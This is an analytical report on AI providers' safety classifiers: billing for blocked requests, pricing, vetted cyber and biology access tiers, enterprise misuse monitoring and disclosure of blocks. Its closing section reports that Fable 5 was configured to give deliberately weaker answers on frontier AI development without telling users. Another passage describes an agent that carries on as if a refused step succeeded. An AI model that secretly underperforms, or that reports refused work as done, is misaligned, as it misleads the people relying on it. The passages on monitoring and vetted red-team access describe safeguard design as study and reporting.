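Three OpenAI documents describe the checks, but none mentions whether the customer pays for a blocked request. *Cybersecurity checks* explains that a flagged request can end in an error, sometimes in the middle of a streamed answer. According to *Safety checks*, a request that fails a biology or chemistry check can stop before the customer sees any tokens. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises users to narrow a blocked request and try again.

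A 2024 complaint shows why a written rule would help. In the OpenAI forum thread *Openai keeps billing me for failed requests*, a customer claimed to have paid over $100 for batches of maths questions that the system had rejected as possible policy violations. Nobody from OpenAI confirmed or denied this in the thread, and the case is too old to show how OpenAI bills today.

A flagged Astra task that runs through the API stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Losing a long task could cost more than losing a single question. If an agent had already read 2 million uncached tokens at the standard rate, it would have used $20 of input without finishing the job.

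OpenAI may also suspend access to its cyber models after repeated suspicious activity, and it mentions a seven-day period in its appeal instructions. If a suspension covers a whole company that depends on the model, a week without access would probably cost far more than the blocked requests.

Google has a clearer rule for failed requests. According to a copy of its billing FAQ hosted by Apidog, customers do not pay for tokens when a request fails with a 400 or 500 error, although the request still counts against their quota. This rule may not cover safety blocks, because Google Cloud's documentation describes a blocked prompt as producing a response with a field that explains the block.

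One customer reports in *Issue*, a post on Google's developer forum, that Gemini 3 Pro blocked unsafe prompts without using any tokens, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a refusal and Google charged for the input, the reasoning and the answer. The report is unconfirmed but plausible, because a model that declines a request itself has to process it first. Another customer points out in *Veo 3.1 Fast* that the guidelines for Google's video model do not explicitly cover how Google bills safety blocks.

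xAI still listed its fee for violations on 10 October 2026. When its system catches a breach of the usage guidelines before generation in the Responses API, one of the interfaces for developers, the customer pays $0.05. In other cases, xAI charges for the generation even though the request broke the rules. It does not separate biology from cyber or make an exception for subjects where its system makes more mistakes.

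A flat $0.05 fee is proportionally highest for short requests. Grok 4.7 costs $2 per million input tokens for prompts under 200,000 tokens, so the fee equals the normal price of 25,000 input tokens. For a 500-token question, it is 50 times the normal input cost. If xAI does not also charge for the input, a customer whose 100,000-token request is blocked pays a quarter of the normal input cost.

xAI's five-cent fee is a somewhat better deterrent against someone who tests many short prompts. Sending 12,000 test requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $600 under xAI's rule, compared with $120 on Fable 5. But a legitimate user who asks a short question also pays five cents if xAI's system wrongly classifies the question as a violation.

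## Does stronger screening raise the price of the model itself?

Anthropic's list prices show no surcharge for stronger screening. Fable and Mythos cost the same, although Fable's classifiers block far more, and Opus 5.5 costs less than Opus 5, although it screens more biology. Customers still pay for the safeguards indirectly, because Anthropic has to cover its costs through sales. But running the classifiers probably accounts for no more than a few percent of the price, too little to explain why Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much as Opus 5.5.

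### One model with two levels of screening

The best test compares two products that differ only in their screening. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come close because they share an underlying model. Anthropic launched both at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If Fable's price included an extra charge for its classifiers, Mythos should have been cheaper.

The two models in each later pair also have the same prices. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, both 5.1 models cost $10 and $50, and both 5.2 models cost $8 and $40.

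Fable's price has not followed its screening over time either. When Anthropic reported large cuts in cyber and biology interventions in September, the base price stayed the same, though Axios noted a 75% cut in the charge for reusing text the model had already processed. In November, the price fell 20% with Fable 5.2. Help Net Security reported that this version produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with drops of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology.

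Fable's 20% price cut in November is more likely to reflect cheaper operation than lighter screening, because Mythos got the same cut. Anthropic promoted both models for their cost and speed efficiency, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and they generate text up to 30% faster than the 5.1 models. Competition may also have contributed to the cuts.

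The equal prices of Fable and Mythos rule out a visible surcharge on Fable, but not a higher price for both models. Anthropic may spread the cost of the classifiers over everyone who uses the underlying model, in which case Mythos customers help pay for screening they don't get. Mythos also has costs of its own, such as vetting its users.

Large customers may not pay the list price, either. New model pricing and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). If Mythos and Fable customers negotiate different discounts, the list prices won't reflect the difference.

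Customers can also get less for the same price. If every attempt cost the same, a Fable 5.1 customer would pay about 9% more per completed task than a Mythos 5.1 customer, based on Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores. The true difference is probably smaller, because Opus 4.8 handled the diverted cyber tasks at a lower price.

### Comparing models of different strength

The table sets list prices beside the main topics that each model's classifiers restrict.

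| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | Offensive tasks | Narrow weapons screening |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | Offensive tasks | Dual-use research |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | Offensive tasks, with a wide safety margin | Much dual-use research |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | High-risk tasks | Most research tasks |
| Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Reduced for vetted users | Reduced for vetted organisations |
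| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | Large-scale searches for flaws, chained exploits | Some practical laboratory help |

Comparing Fable 5.1 with Opus 5.5 seems at first to support the claim that users pay for stronger screening. Fable 5.1 has somewhat stricter safeguards and costs 2.5 times as much as Opus 5.5, though Anthropic says Opus 5.5 matches it on most work. The blogger thezvi went further in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writing that Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic clearly the best model on the market.

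Screening is still a poor explanation for the price gap, because the two models have much the same rules. Fable 5.1 may need more computing per token, but Anthropic does not publish either model's size. Anthropic may also charge more because some customers need Fable for the hardest problems. It recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday work and Fable 5.2 for the most ambitious technical projects, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*.

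Capability is a confounding factor because it affects both a model's price and how broadly it is screened. A more capable model usually takes more computing to run, and customers will pay more for it. Anthropic also screens more topics on a model that could do more damage. Expensive models would therefore tend to have broader screening even if the classifiers cost nothing.

A model's price can fall even as its screening broadens. Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5 and has broader biology screening, but costs 20% less. If the broader screening raised Anthropic's costs, savings elsewhere or competition still brought the price down.

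Price can also change a lot while the model stays the same. Fable 5.2 has an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly and costs twice as much, at $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens.

### How much of the price the classifiers could explain

The published overhead figures range from about 1% to 23.7% of the main model's computing. To turn them into a share of the price, one also needs to know how much of the price pays for running the model and its classifiers:

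**classifier share of the price = s × r ÷ (1 + r)**

Here s is the share of the price that pays for this computing, and r is the overhead as a fraction of the main model's computing.

Anthropic doesn't publish s for Fable, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion, or 55% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic also needs computing to develop new models, so the share spent on serving customers is probably lower.

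The table applies the formula to $100 of customer spending. The middle column uses the 4.5% from the earlier hypothetical case of broader coverage. The last row assumes, for illustration, that half of Anthropic's computing bill goes to developing models.

| Share of the price that pays for serving (s) | 1% overhead | 4.5% overhead | 23.7% overhead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | $0.99 | $4.31 | $19.16 |
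| 55% | $0.54 | $2.37 | $10.54 |
| 27.5% | $0.27 | $1.18 | $5.27 |

With a 4.5% overhead and a 55% share, the classifiers account for about 19 cents of Fable 5.2's $8 input price. Even in the most extreme case in the table, they account for $1.92 of Fable 5.1's $10 input price, which is less than the $6 gap to Opus 5.5.

These estimates could be wrong for Fable. The 55% is an average across everything Anthropic sells, and the overhead figures cover only weapons screening. But the 23.7% overhead is from the older design, so the right-hand column is probably too high.

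### Staff, margins and lost customers

Safeguards also need staff, for example to write the rules and investigate accounts. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). If a tenth of them worked on safeguards and each cost $1 million a year (both numbers are invented), the total would be $530 million, about 1.5% of the roughly $35 billion that Anthropic earned over the previous 12 months. Staff could therefore cost at least as much as the classifiers' computing.

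Whether customers or shareholders bear these costs depends partly on Anthropic's profit margin. Observer reports an operating margin of minus 3% for the third quarter. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) gives an adjusted margin of about 15% for the same quarter and attributes the operating loss mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity under expensive short-term contracts. Neither margin shows how much Anthropic earns on Fable, because it could make a large profit on each Fable request and still lose money overall.

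One reason Anthropic might absorb some of the cost is that it is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, says it has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, repeats this. This duty allows Anthropic to accept lower profits for the sake of safety but doesn't require it to keep safeguard costs out of its prices.

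Enforcement can also cost a provider revenue. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which cites its S-1. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.24 billion total.

Anthropic earned this money before it restricted or closed the accounts, so the estimate doesn't measure what enforcement has cost so far. The company expanded its detection systems in August and September and expects the share to shrink, but warns that this could slow its growth. The estimate may also change as Anthropic finds more violations, and some customers may come back through new accounts.

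The 5–7% covers violations of commercial terms as well as usage policies, so it does not measure cyberattacks or weapons research either. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) says the figure likely includes AI developers who trained their own models on Claude's answers. That is plausible given the size of the alleged distillation campaigns, but the filing does not identify the customers, and Asianet Newsable found no further detail about distillation in the amended version.

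If Anthropic lost all of this revenue, the loss would probably exceed the cost of running efficient classifiers. Based on the 55% share, a 1% computing overhead for classifiers would cost at most about $180 million over the nine months. But Anthropic would no longer need computing to serve those accounts, so its profit would fall by less than its revenue. The freed capacity could be especially valuable while Anthropic is paying high prices for short-term computing.

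Safeguards may also drive away customers who follow the rules. Thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to Fable's data retention problems, which Anthropic discusses in the filing, but also to unpopular Opus models and competition from Astra. The separate effect of the 30-day retention rule is therefore unknown. In September, Anthropic introduced protections for businesses that it called equivalent to keeping no data, Axios reported.

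Anthropic also postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express's report on the filing. EconoTimes and Mint give no figure from the filing for the cost of the safeguards. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much of any model's price pays for them. But Anthropic cut Fable's price soon after it tightened enforcement, so any upward pressure on the price from lost revenue was weaker than the reasons for the cut.

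### Screening sold as a separate service

Cloud companies sell screening separately to businesses that want to filter their own applications. After a price cut in December 2024, Amazon charged $0.15 per 1,000 text units for the content filters in its Bedrock Guardrails service. A text unit holds up to 1,000 characters, so at about four characters per token, screening a million tokens would cost about $0.60.

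At that rate, screening a task with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens would cost about 4 cents, compared with $1.00 to run the task on Fable 5.2. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation interface that checks text for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. Running it still uses computing, but OpenAI may benefit when applications built on its models cause fewer problems.

These prices suggest that ordinary content screening is cheap, though they may have changed since. They are a weak guide to the cost of Fable's classifiers, which have to tell dangerous virology from useful virology and resist determined attackers. A business that adds a moderation filter to Fable pays for that filter on top of Anthropic's own screening.

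### Delay and engineering work

OpenAI says its second check can slow an answer, and price lists don't include the value of that lost time. Fable 5.2's fast mode gives a rough estimate of it. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, the 15,000-token answer in the example takes five minutes. Fast mode could cut this to two minutes for an extra $1.00, or about 33 cents for each minute saved. For a customer who finds that worthwhile, a safety check that added one minute would be equivalent to raising the task's list price by at least a third. The delay wouldn't matter to someone who reads the answer the next morning.

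Developers also spend time writing code to handle refusals, dealing with prompts that trigger a classifier by accident, and retesting the application when the provider changes its rules. If this takes an engineer three eight-hour days at $100 an hour, it costs $2,400, as much as 2,400 of the example tasks. That equals two years of model use for a laboratory that runs 100 such tasks a month, but only 2.4% of one month's use for a company that runs 100,000.

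## Who can have the screening reduced, and on what terms?

Security professionals can get reduced cyber screening on Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models if they prove who they are and what work they do. Anthropic accepts individuals for defensive work but only organisations for penetration testing. Its main condition is monitoring rather than a fee, and the people and organisations it accepts normally have to let it store their traffic and check it for misuse. Biologists need separate approval. Google has used vetting mainly to decide who could try its strongest model first.

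### What vetting can establish

Trusted access means giving vetted users a model with some of its screening reduced or removed. Since a penetration tester and a criminal may send the same words, the provider looks for evidence outside the conversation, such as a professional accreditation or written permission from a system's owner.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who want help writing exploits, 900 want it for legitimate work. If a vetting process admits 90% of the legitimate applicants and 1% of the others, it lets in 810 professionals and one attacker. The other 90 professionals stay under the normal screening. If all 1,000 people make the same request, a classifier that screens only the request has to let through all of them or none.

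An attacker who gets an account with reduced screening can do more damage than one who gets a single request past a classifier, because the reduced screening applies to everything the account sends. Vetting can confirm an applicant's identity, employer and past work at the time of the check, but not that the owner of a system tested later has agreed to the test, or that the person using the account is the one the provider checked. A stolen password is more useful to an attacker if it opens an account with fewer blocks, so providers add login rules and monitoring to the initial check.

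### Anthropic's programmes for security work

Anthropic started with two programmes. On 7 April 2026, Project Glasswing gave eleven partners in critical infrastructure access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). The Cyber Verification Program followed in mid-April. It was open to independent researchers and small security firms, but reduced screening only on Opus and Sonnet models. Its first cohort was small. By late May, AppSec Santa, whose author had applied, could name only three companies.

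Glasswing's results are part of Anthropic's case for wider access. Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The count comes from 33 reports, and the organisations sorted their findings in different ways, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Ordinary scans would probably have found some of these flaws too, so the total doesn't measure what Mythos added. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone fixes it. When Anthropic (2026) launched a wider effort on 8 October to help defenders, it admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

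On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers, which it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). All three tiers cover Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic has since added Mythos 5.2. The programme does not cover Fable, but members can use Mythos, which is the same model with fewer safeguards, at the same price.

Defense Access lets people who protect systems investigate break-ins, analyse malware and check whether a suspected flaw is real. Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters and individual researchers can apply. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and is open only to organisations. Specialized Access is for the few organisations with permission to run test attacks on systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank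 transfers. Glasswing members move into this tier and need no new approval for the models they already use.

Some activities stay prohibited in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass data destruction and physical damage. Under Red Team Access, classifiers still block ransomware deployment and tests of high-risk safety systems in real time, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

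Anthropic tested how much each tier allows by having Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage cyber operations, five times each. Without membership, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

The last result is a success rate of 68%, and ETV Bharat reports 67.6% for the model with no safeguards. On this test, the classifiers gave no measurable protection against a Red Team member, so safety depends almost entirely on admitting trustworthy people and noticing if one of them misuses the access. The Defense Access result is more reassuring, since a dishonest member would still run into a block in most attacks. But the test included no ordinary defensive work, so it doesn't measure how often the classifiers block legitimate work at that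 tier. Anthropic warns members to expect some blocks on work that their tier allows.

### What applicants have to prove

An individual who wants Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. Both must describe their security work.

Red Team Access requires more evidence. A company's own testing team must document the company's security programme, name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and give proof of skill, such as professional certificates. A testing firm can qualify with a single item from a list, such as a recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm with nothing on the list must be at least a year old, have two certified testers and supply a recent report or client reference.

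Applicants for Specialized Access have to show that they are authorized to test the systems in question and explain which tasks the Red Team tier blocks. A company doesn't qualify just by running a power grid, because most operators only need to defend their grids. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

The programme also limits the damage from stolen accounts. Defense Access members need a second login step and must replace their API keys, the codes that let software use an account, at least every seven days. From 15 December, the login method must resist phishing, and API keys will no longer work for this tier. The two higher tiers require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Applicants attest to these controls themselves, so a careless company could claim controls it does not fully apply.

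Red Team Access allows up to 75 users per organisation, and Specialized Access allows up to 25. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit, and if an organisation exceeds it, all its workspaces lose the reduced screening. A company with 30 administrators therefore could not use Specialized Access in that console until it removed some of them.

Membership seems to be free, since Anthropic said in July that the original programme was, but members pay for the models they use. Pro subscribers must buy extra credits to use Mythos, while Max and Ultra subscribers can spend up to half their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined. For a small company, meeting the security rules may cost more than using the models.

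### A separate approval for biology

The Cyber Verification Program changes only the cyber screening. If a drug company has Red Team Access for its security staff, the classifiers could still block its toxicologists. Life-science organisations need separate vetting to get reduced biology screening on Mythos.

Vetting is probably harder in biology than in cybersecurity. If a bank has approved a test of its own systems, the tester's work is legitimate. A laboratory can show its licences and funding, but its proposed experiment may be useful for both a vaccine and a weapon, and others can misuse the published results. Anthropic had the chikungunya researchers' grant application and still could not establish whether anyone wanted a weapon.

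### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's main programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, had three levels for the GPT-5.5 models, the lowest of which was the standard safeguards, according to Black & White Path's *OpenAI Enforces Phishing‑Resistant MFA for High‑Privilege AI Accounts Starting June 1 2026*. Since 1 June, members have needed a phishing-resistant login method, and Anthropic will extend the same requirement to its lowest tier in December. AppSec Santa reports that OpenAI restricted a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders on 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic did the same with Mythos Preview.

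OpenAI offers its newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to customers of its Daybreak Red programme, for the same tasks that Anthropic's Red Team Access covers. Vetting also has a similar effect at both companies, since Astra too completes most exploit tasks once OpenAI relaxes its safeguards for vetted defenders. Judging by its name, Trusted Access for Cyber would not help a biologist whose laboratory question Astra refuses.

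Google mainly gave vetted cyber defenders a head start with Gemini 4 Argon. They had the model for about two weeks before the public release, so they could look for flaws before attackers had the same tool. This requires much less trust than permanently reduced screening, but it doesn't help a penetration tester whom the public version refuses today.

### The 30-day rule

In June, Anthropic began keeping all traffic from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, without training on it, to detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave an example of such an attack in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software, then ask in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect.

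The rule conflicted with zero data retention, a contract term that stops the provider from keeping a customer's prompts and answers. Many banks, law firms and health companies depend on this term because they must control who sees privileged documents or patient data. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic predicted that these customers would dislike the rule and that it could hurt the business if competitors did not adopt it. Customers did object, and competitors did not adopt the rule. OpenAI continued to offer zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models, and in August it previewed a way to look for misuse across conversations without access to sensitive customer data.

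On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own solution in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, while others had to wait. Anthropic had argued that it could not detect the most sophisticated misuse without stored data, so it evidently accepted a gap in its monitoring for customers it knew well. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June rule still applied to subscribers who are not enterprise customers.

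### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has been in public beta since 23 November. Anthropic used to both store the traffic and search it for misuse, and the program separates the two. The customer stores the prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, and Anthropic deletes its temporary copies. Automated software searches the stored data from time to time in 15-minute scans, Metz reports.

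If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. A case gives the type of harm, its status and the ID numbers of the transcripts, but not their text (Abdullahi, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). The team investigates and reports back to Anthropic, which also gets an alert but cannot open the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own platform, the cloud company runs the monitoring (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

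The system counts as zero retention because Anthropic keeps nothing, but customers have to store the records for 30 days. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the records can include the model's reasoning and that Anthropic's system stores them in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot open directly. An investigator may therefore need the customer's own logs to see what a flagged conversation contained. One likely reason for the format is to prevent distillation, since a customer that could read the reasoning could also train a model on it.

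On Anthropic's platform, the beta covers only requests sent through the main programming interface. It does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. A hospital that needs zero retention for patient records would have to keep them out of those features. Support for Microsoft's cloud is still to come.

Anthropic charges nothing for the system, so the customer pays only its cloud provider, for storage, reading and writing data, and managing the keys. Anthropic expects these fees to be "immaterial", and a rough calculation supports this. A billion input tokens cost $8,000 on Fable 5.2 without caching. At four bytes per token, they are 4 gigabytes of data, which would cost about 12 cents a month to store at an assumed price of 3 cents per gigabyte. Even if the other fees made the total a hundred times higher, it would be $12.

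Staff time could cost the customer far more. Suppose a company has 100,000 conversations a month and the system wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If each false alarm takes half an hour to investigate, the security team spends 50 hours a month on false alarms. Under the June rule, Anthropic's staff would have done much of this work. Many regulated companies still prefer the new arrangement because their own reviewers already have permission to see the material.

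Self-review works well when the customer is the victim, such as when someone steals a password or an AI agent breaks into a database. It works less well when the customer is the attacker, because a dishonest company can report a real attack as a false alarm. Anthropic would still see the number and type of alerts and could close the account, but it could not check the customer's explanation against the text. The choice of eligible customers is therefore an important part of the protection.

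Enterprise Frontier Safeguards doesn't reduce any blocking, so a company that also wants fewer cyber blocks has to join the Cyber Verification Program. That programme normally requires data retention and lets people at Anthropic review automated alerts. Members with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can already use it with zero retention for internal work. In early December, Anthropic still said that members would be able to use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards within the programme in the future, once the system is generally available.

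### Waiting times, small firms and national limits

Defense Access is the quickest to get. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer all applications within seven business days, and by December its target for this tier was two days. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but Anthropic says high demand is slowing reviews. Specialized Access has no target. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

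The wait is longer for a penetration tester who works for clients. Membership covers only an organisation's own systems, so after getting Red Team Access, the testing firm needs a second approval for its client service, which takes about another week. If it uses Mythos through a cloud provider, it may have to wait five more business days. Even if every step meets its target time, the total wait is about four weeks. A bank cannot shorten the process by sharing its own access, because Anthropic wants outside testers to apply for theirs separately. Once approved, the tester can give the bank finished reports, but the bank may not prompt the model or see its raw answers.

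Anthropic loosened its rules for companies that sell security software between October and December. In October, it did not accept applications for any product that customers operate themselves. By December, it accepted defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Vendors whose customers type their own questions still cannot get approval.

Independent researchers are at a disadvantage because they can only get Defense Access, which lets them confirm a flaw but not develop an exploit. The two are hard to separate, since exploiting a flaw is often the most convincing way to confirm it. On Anthropic's Team plan, the reduced screening applies to everyone on the plan, so a small firm must not use that account to serve customers until Anthropic has approved the service. The firm could keep its client work in a separate account.

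Access through other companies' software is also limited. A programmer who uses Claude in a third-party coding tool needs an enrolment link from the tool's maker, and not every maker takes part. Specialized Access is unavailable in these tools. On Amazon Bedrock, only organisations with a retention exemption can join, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of alerts. Anthropic says it is working to include other Bedrock customers.

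Anthropic also considers the laws of the country where an applicant operates, and whether someone could divert the model's abilities or force the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious with companies that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. A European telephone company that wants Specialized Access to test attacks on its own network needs a review in which the US government takes part, and it may hesitate to describe its weakest systems to a foreign government.

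Anthropic replies that it wants to give defenders access as widely as it responsibly can, and that it is working with the US government to admit more organisations at home and abroad. It adds that people without membership can still review code, look for flaws in their own source code and sort security alerts. That is a fair answer for most programmers, but it doesn't help independent exploit developers, who have no way to apply for the tier that covers their work, however honest and well qualified they are.

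### The terms compared

In the table, "not stated" means that the documents discussed here do not give the term.

| Programme | Who can join | Models | Work that vetting opens up | Still blocked or prohibited | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on any paid plan | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Most offensive work | Normal model price |
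| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans, up to 75 users | Same | Also penetration testing and exploit development | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems | Normal model price |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations with permission to test critical systems, up to 25 users | Same | Also attacks on critical infrastructure as a test | Extortion, denial of service, physical damage and other uses banned in every tier | Normal model price |
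| Anthropic, biology access | Vetted life-science organisations | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Some restricted biology research | Not stated | Normal model price |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5 models; later models not stated | Depends on the level | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | A small group of vetted customers | GPT-6 Cyber | Penetration testing and exploit development | Not stated | Not stated |
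| Google, early access to Argon | Vetted cyber defenders, from 30 September until the public release on 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Earlier use of the model; reduced screening not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

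## How clearly are users told what is screened and which model answered?

Most people never apply for reduced screening, so they depend on what the provider tells everyone. Anthropic now tells users of its apps when it switches models and which model answered, and its published rules are more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google or xAI. But for a few days in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5, it deliberately weakened the model's answers to some questions about building advanced AI without telling the people who asked.

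### Four levels of disclosure

Published rules let users see in advance which tasks a provider restricts. A notice shown when a classifier blocks a request explains why an answer is missing or came from another model. Software needs the same information in machine-readable form, such as a category label. Error rates help outsiders judge how well the classifiers follow the rules.

In the table, "not stated" means that the documents discussed here do not give the information.

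| Provider | Published rules | Notice at the time of a block | Machine-readable reason | Published error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four categories of cyber work with examples; shorter lists for other subjects | Yes, in its apps, with the name of the model that answered | Refusal marker, usually with a category | Shares of traffic and sessions affected; no false positive rate for each subject |
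| OpenAI | Examples of restricted work | Some checks offer another model; no silent switch | An error; category not stated | Refusal rates from its own and outside tests |
| Google | Restricted fields | Refusal or end of the conversation | A field that explains the block, on Google Cloud | Safety report includes coverage tests |
| xAI | Restricted fields | Not stated | Not stated | Share of restricted biology requests that Grok 4.1's filter missed |

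Anthropic's disclosure is weakest on error rates. A toxicologist can find out that Fable restricts toxicology, but not how often it blocks a toxicology question that the rules allow.

Published rules can also become outdated when new models are released. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November, but a 24 November version of its developer guide still left the model out of the list of those with classifiers.

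### What users and developers see

Anthropic's own apps switch models by default and show the user a notice. At Fable 5's launch, this applied to the Claude chat app, Claude Code, Cowork, Design and Claude for Microsoft 365, according to Anthropic help text quoted by Constellation Research.

In the API, the developer has to set up the fallback and build any notice to users. Suppose a company's chat tool sends Fable a request for exploit code, and a classifier blocks it before any output. The tool receives status code 200, which means success, with an empty answer, the stop reason "refusal", the category "cyber" and a sentence of explanation. Anthropic may reword that sentence at any time, so it advises developers to display it but not to write code that relies on its wording. Some refusals come with no category or explanation.

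With Anthropic's built-in fallback, the response includes the name of the model that wrote the answer. A marker shows where one model took over from the other and gives the category of the block. But a developer's software can still identify the wrong model when a classifier interrupts a streamed answer. The start of the stream lists Fable, so a program that reads the name only there will attribute Opus's text to Fable.

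When later messages go straight to the substitute model, the responses have no handoff marker, because no model declined those messages. A tool that relies on the marker would announce the switch once and then give no further notice, even if Opus wrote every later answer.

Developers who choose the default routing may not know in advance which model will replace the original. Anthropic chooses the substitute based on the original model and the category, but its Models API, where software can look up a model's details, lists only the permitted substitutes and not the default choices for each model. A hospital that is allowed to use only models it has tested can name its own substitutes, but then it has to maintain the list.

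When people use a model through another company's product, they may also not be told which model answered. In *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a forum thread about the Cursor code editor, a user suspected that Opus was answering some requests sent to Fable 5. According to a reply, the editor had no separate indicator and still showed such requests as Fable 5, although the switch appeared in the usage records and was Anthropic's decision. But fallback in the API is optional, so Cursor had probably turned it on and could have displayed the name of the model that answered.

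A missed refusal can do more damage in automated work. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Heloir Yan, 2026) describes an agent that receives a refusal at step 214 of a long job and carries on as if the step had succeeded. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alarm when the two numbers diverge. It also warns that the fallback setting does not apply to model calls that a tool makes on its own.

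### The silent limits at Fable 5's launch

In its launch post of 9 June, Anthropic said its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered instead. It described a further safeguard only in the new model's 319-page system card. Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) and Interconnects quoted it at the time.

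The passage concerned requests for help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and that Fable would still answer these requests itself, rather than fall back to a different model, but less effectively. The company could weaken the answers by changing the prompt, using a steering vector (numbers that push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction) or applying a small amount of extra training.

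The launch post's promise was literally true, since no other model answered these requests. But a customer who read only the post would reasonably have thought that every new restriction came with a notice.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the limits would have affected at least 30% of their requests. The true share was probably lower, because AI developers tend to be heavy users, but it could still have been far above 0.03%.

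Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the reaction was fierce, including among AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour.

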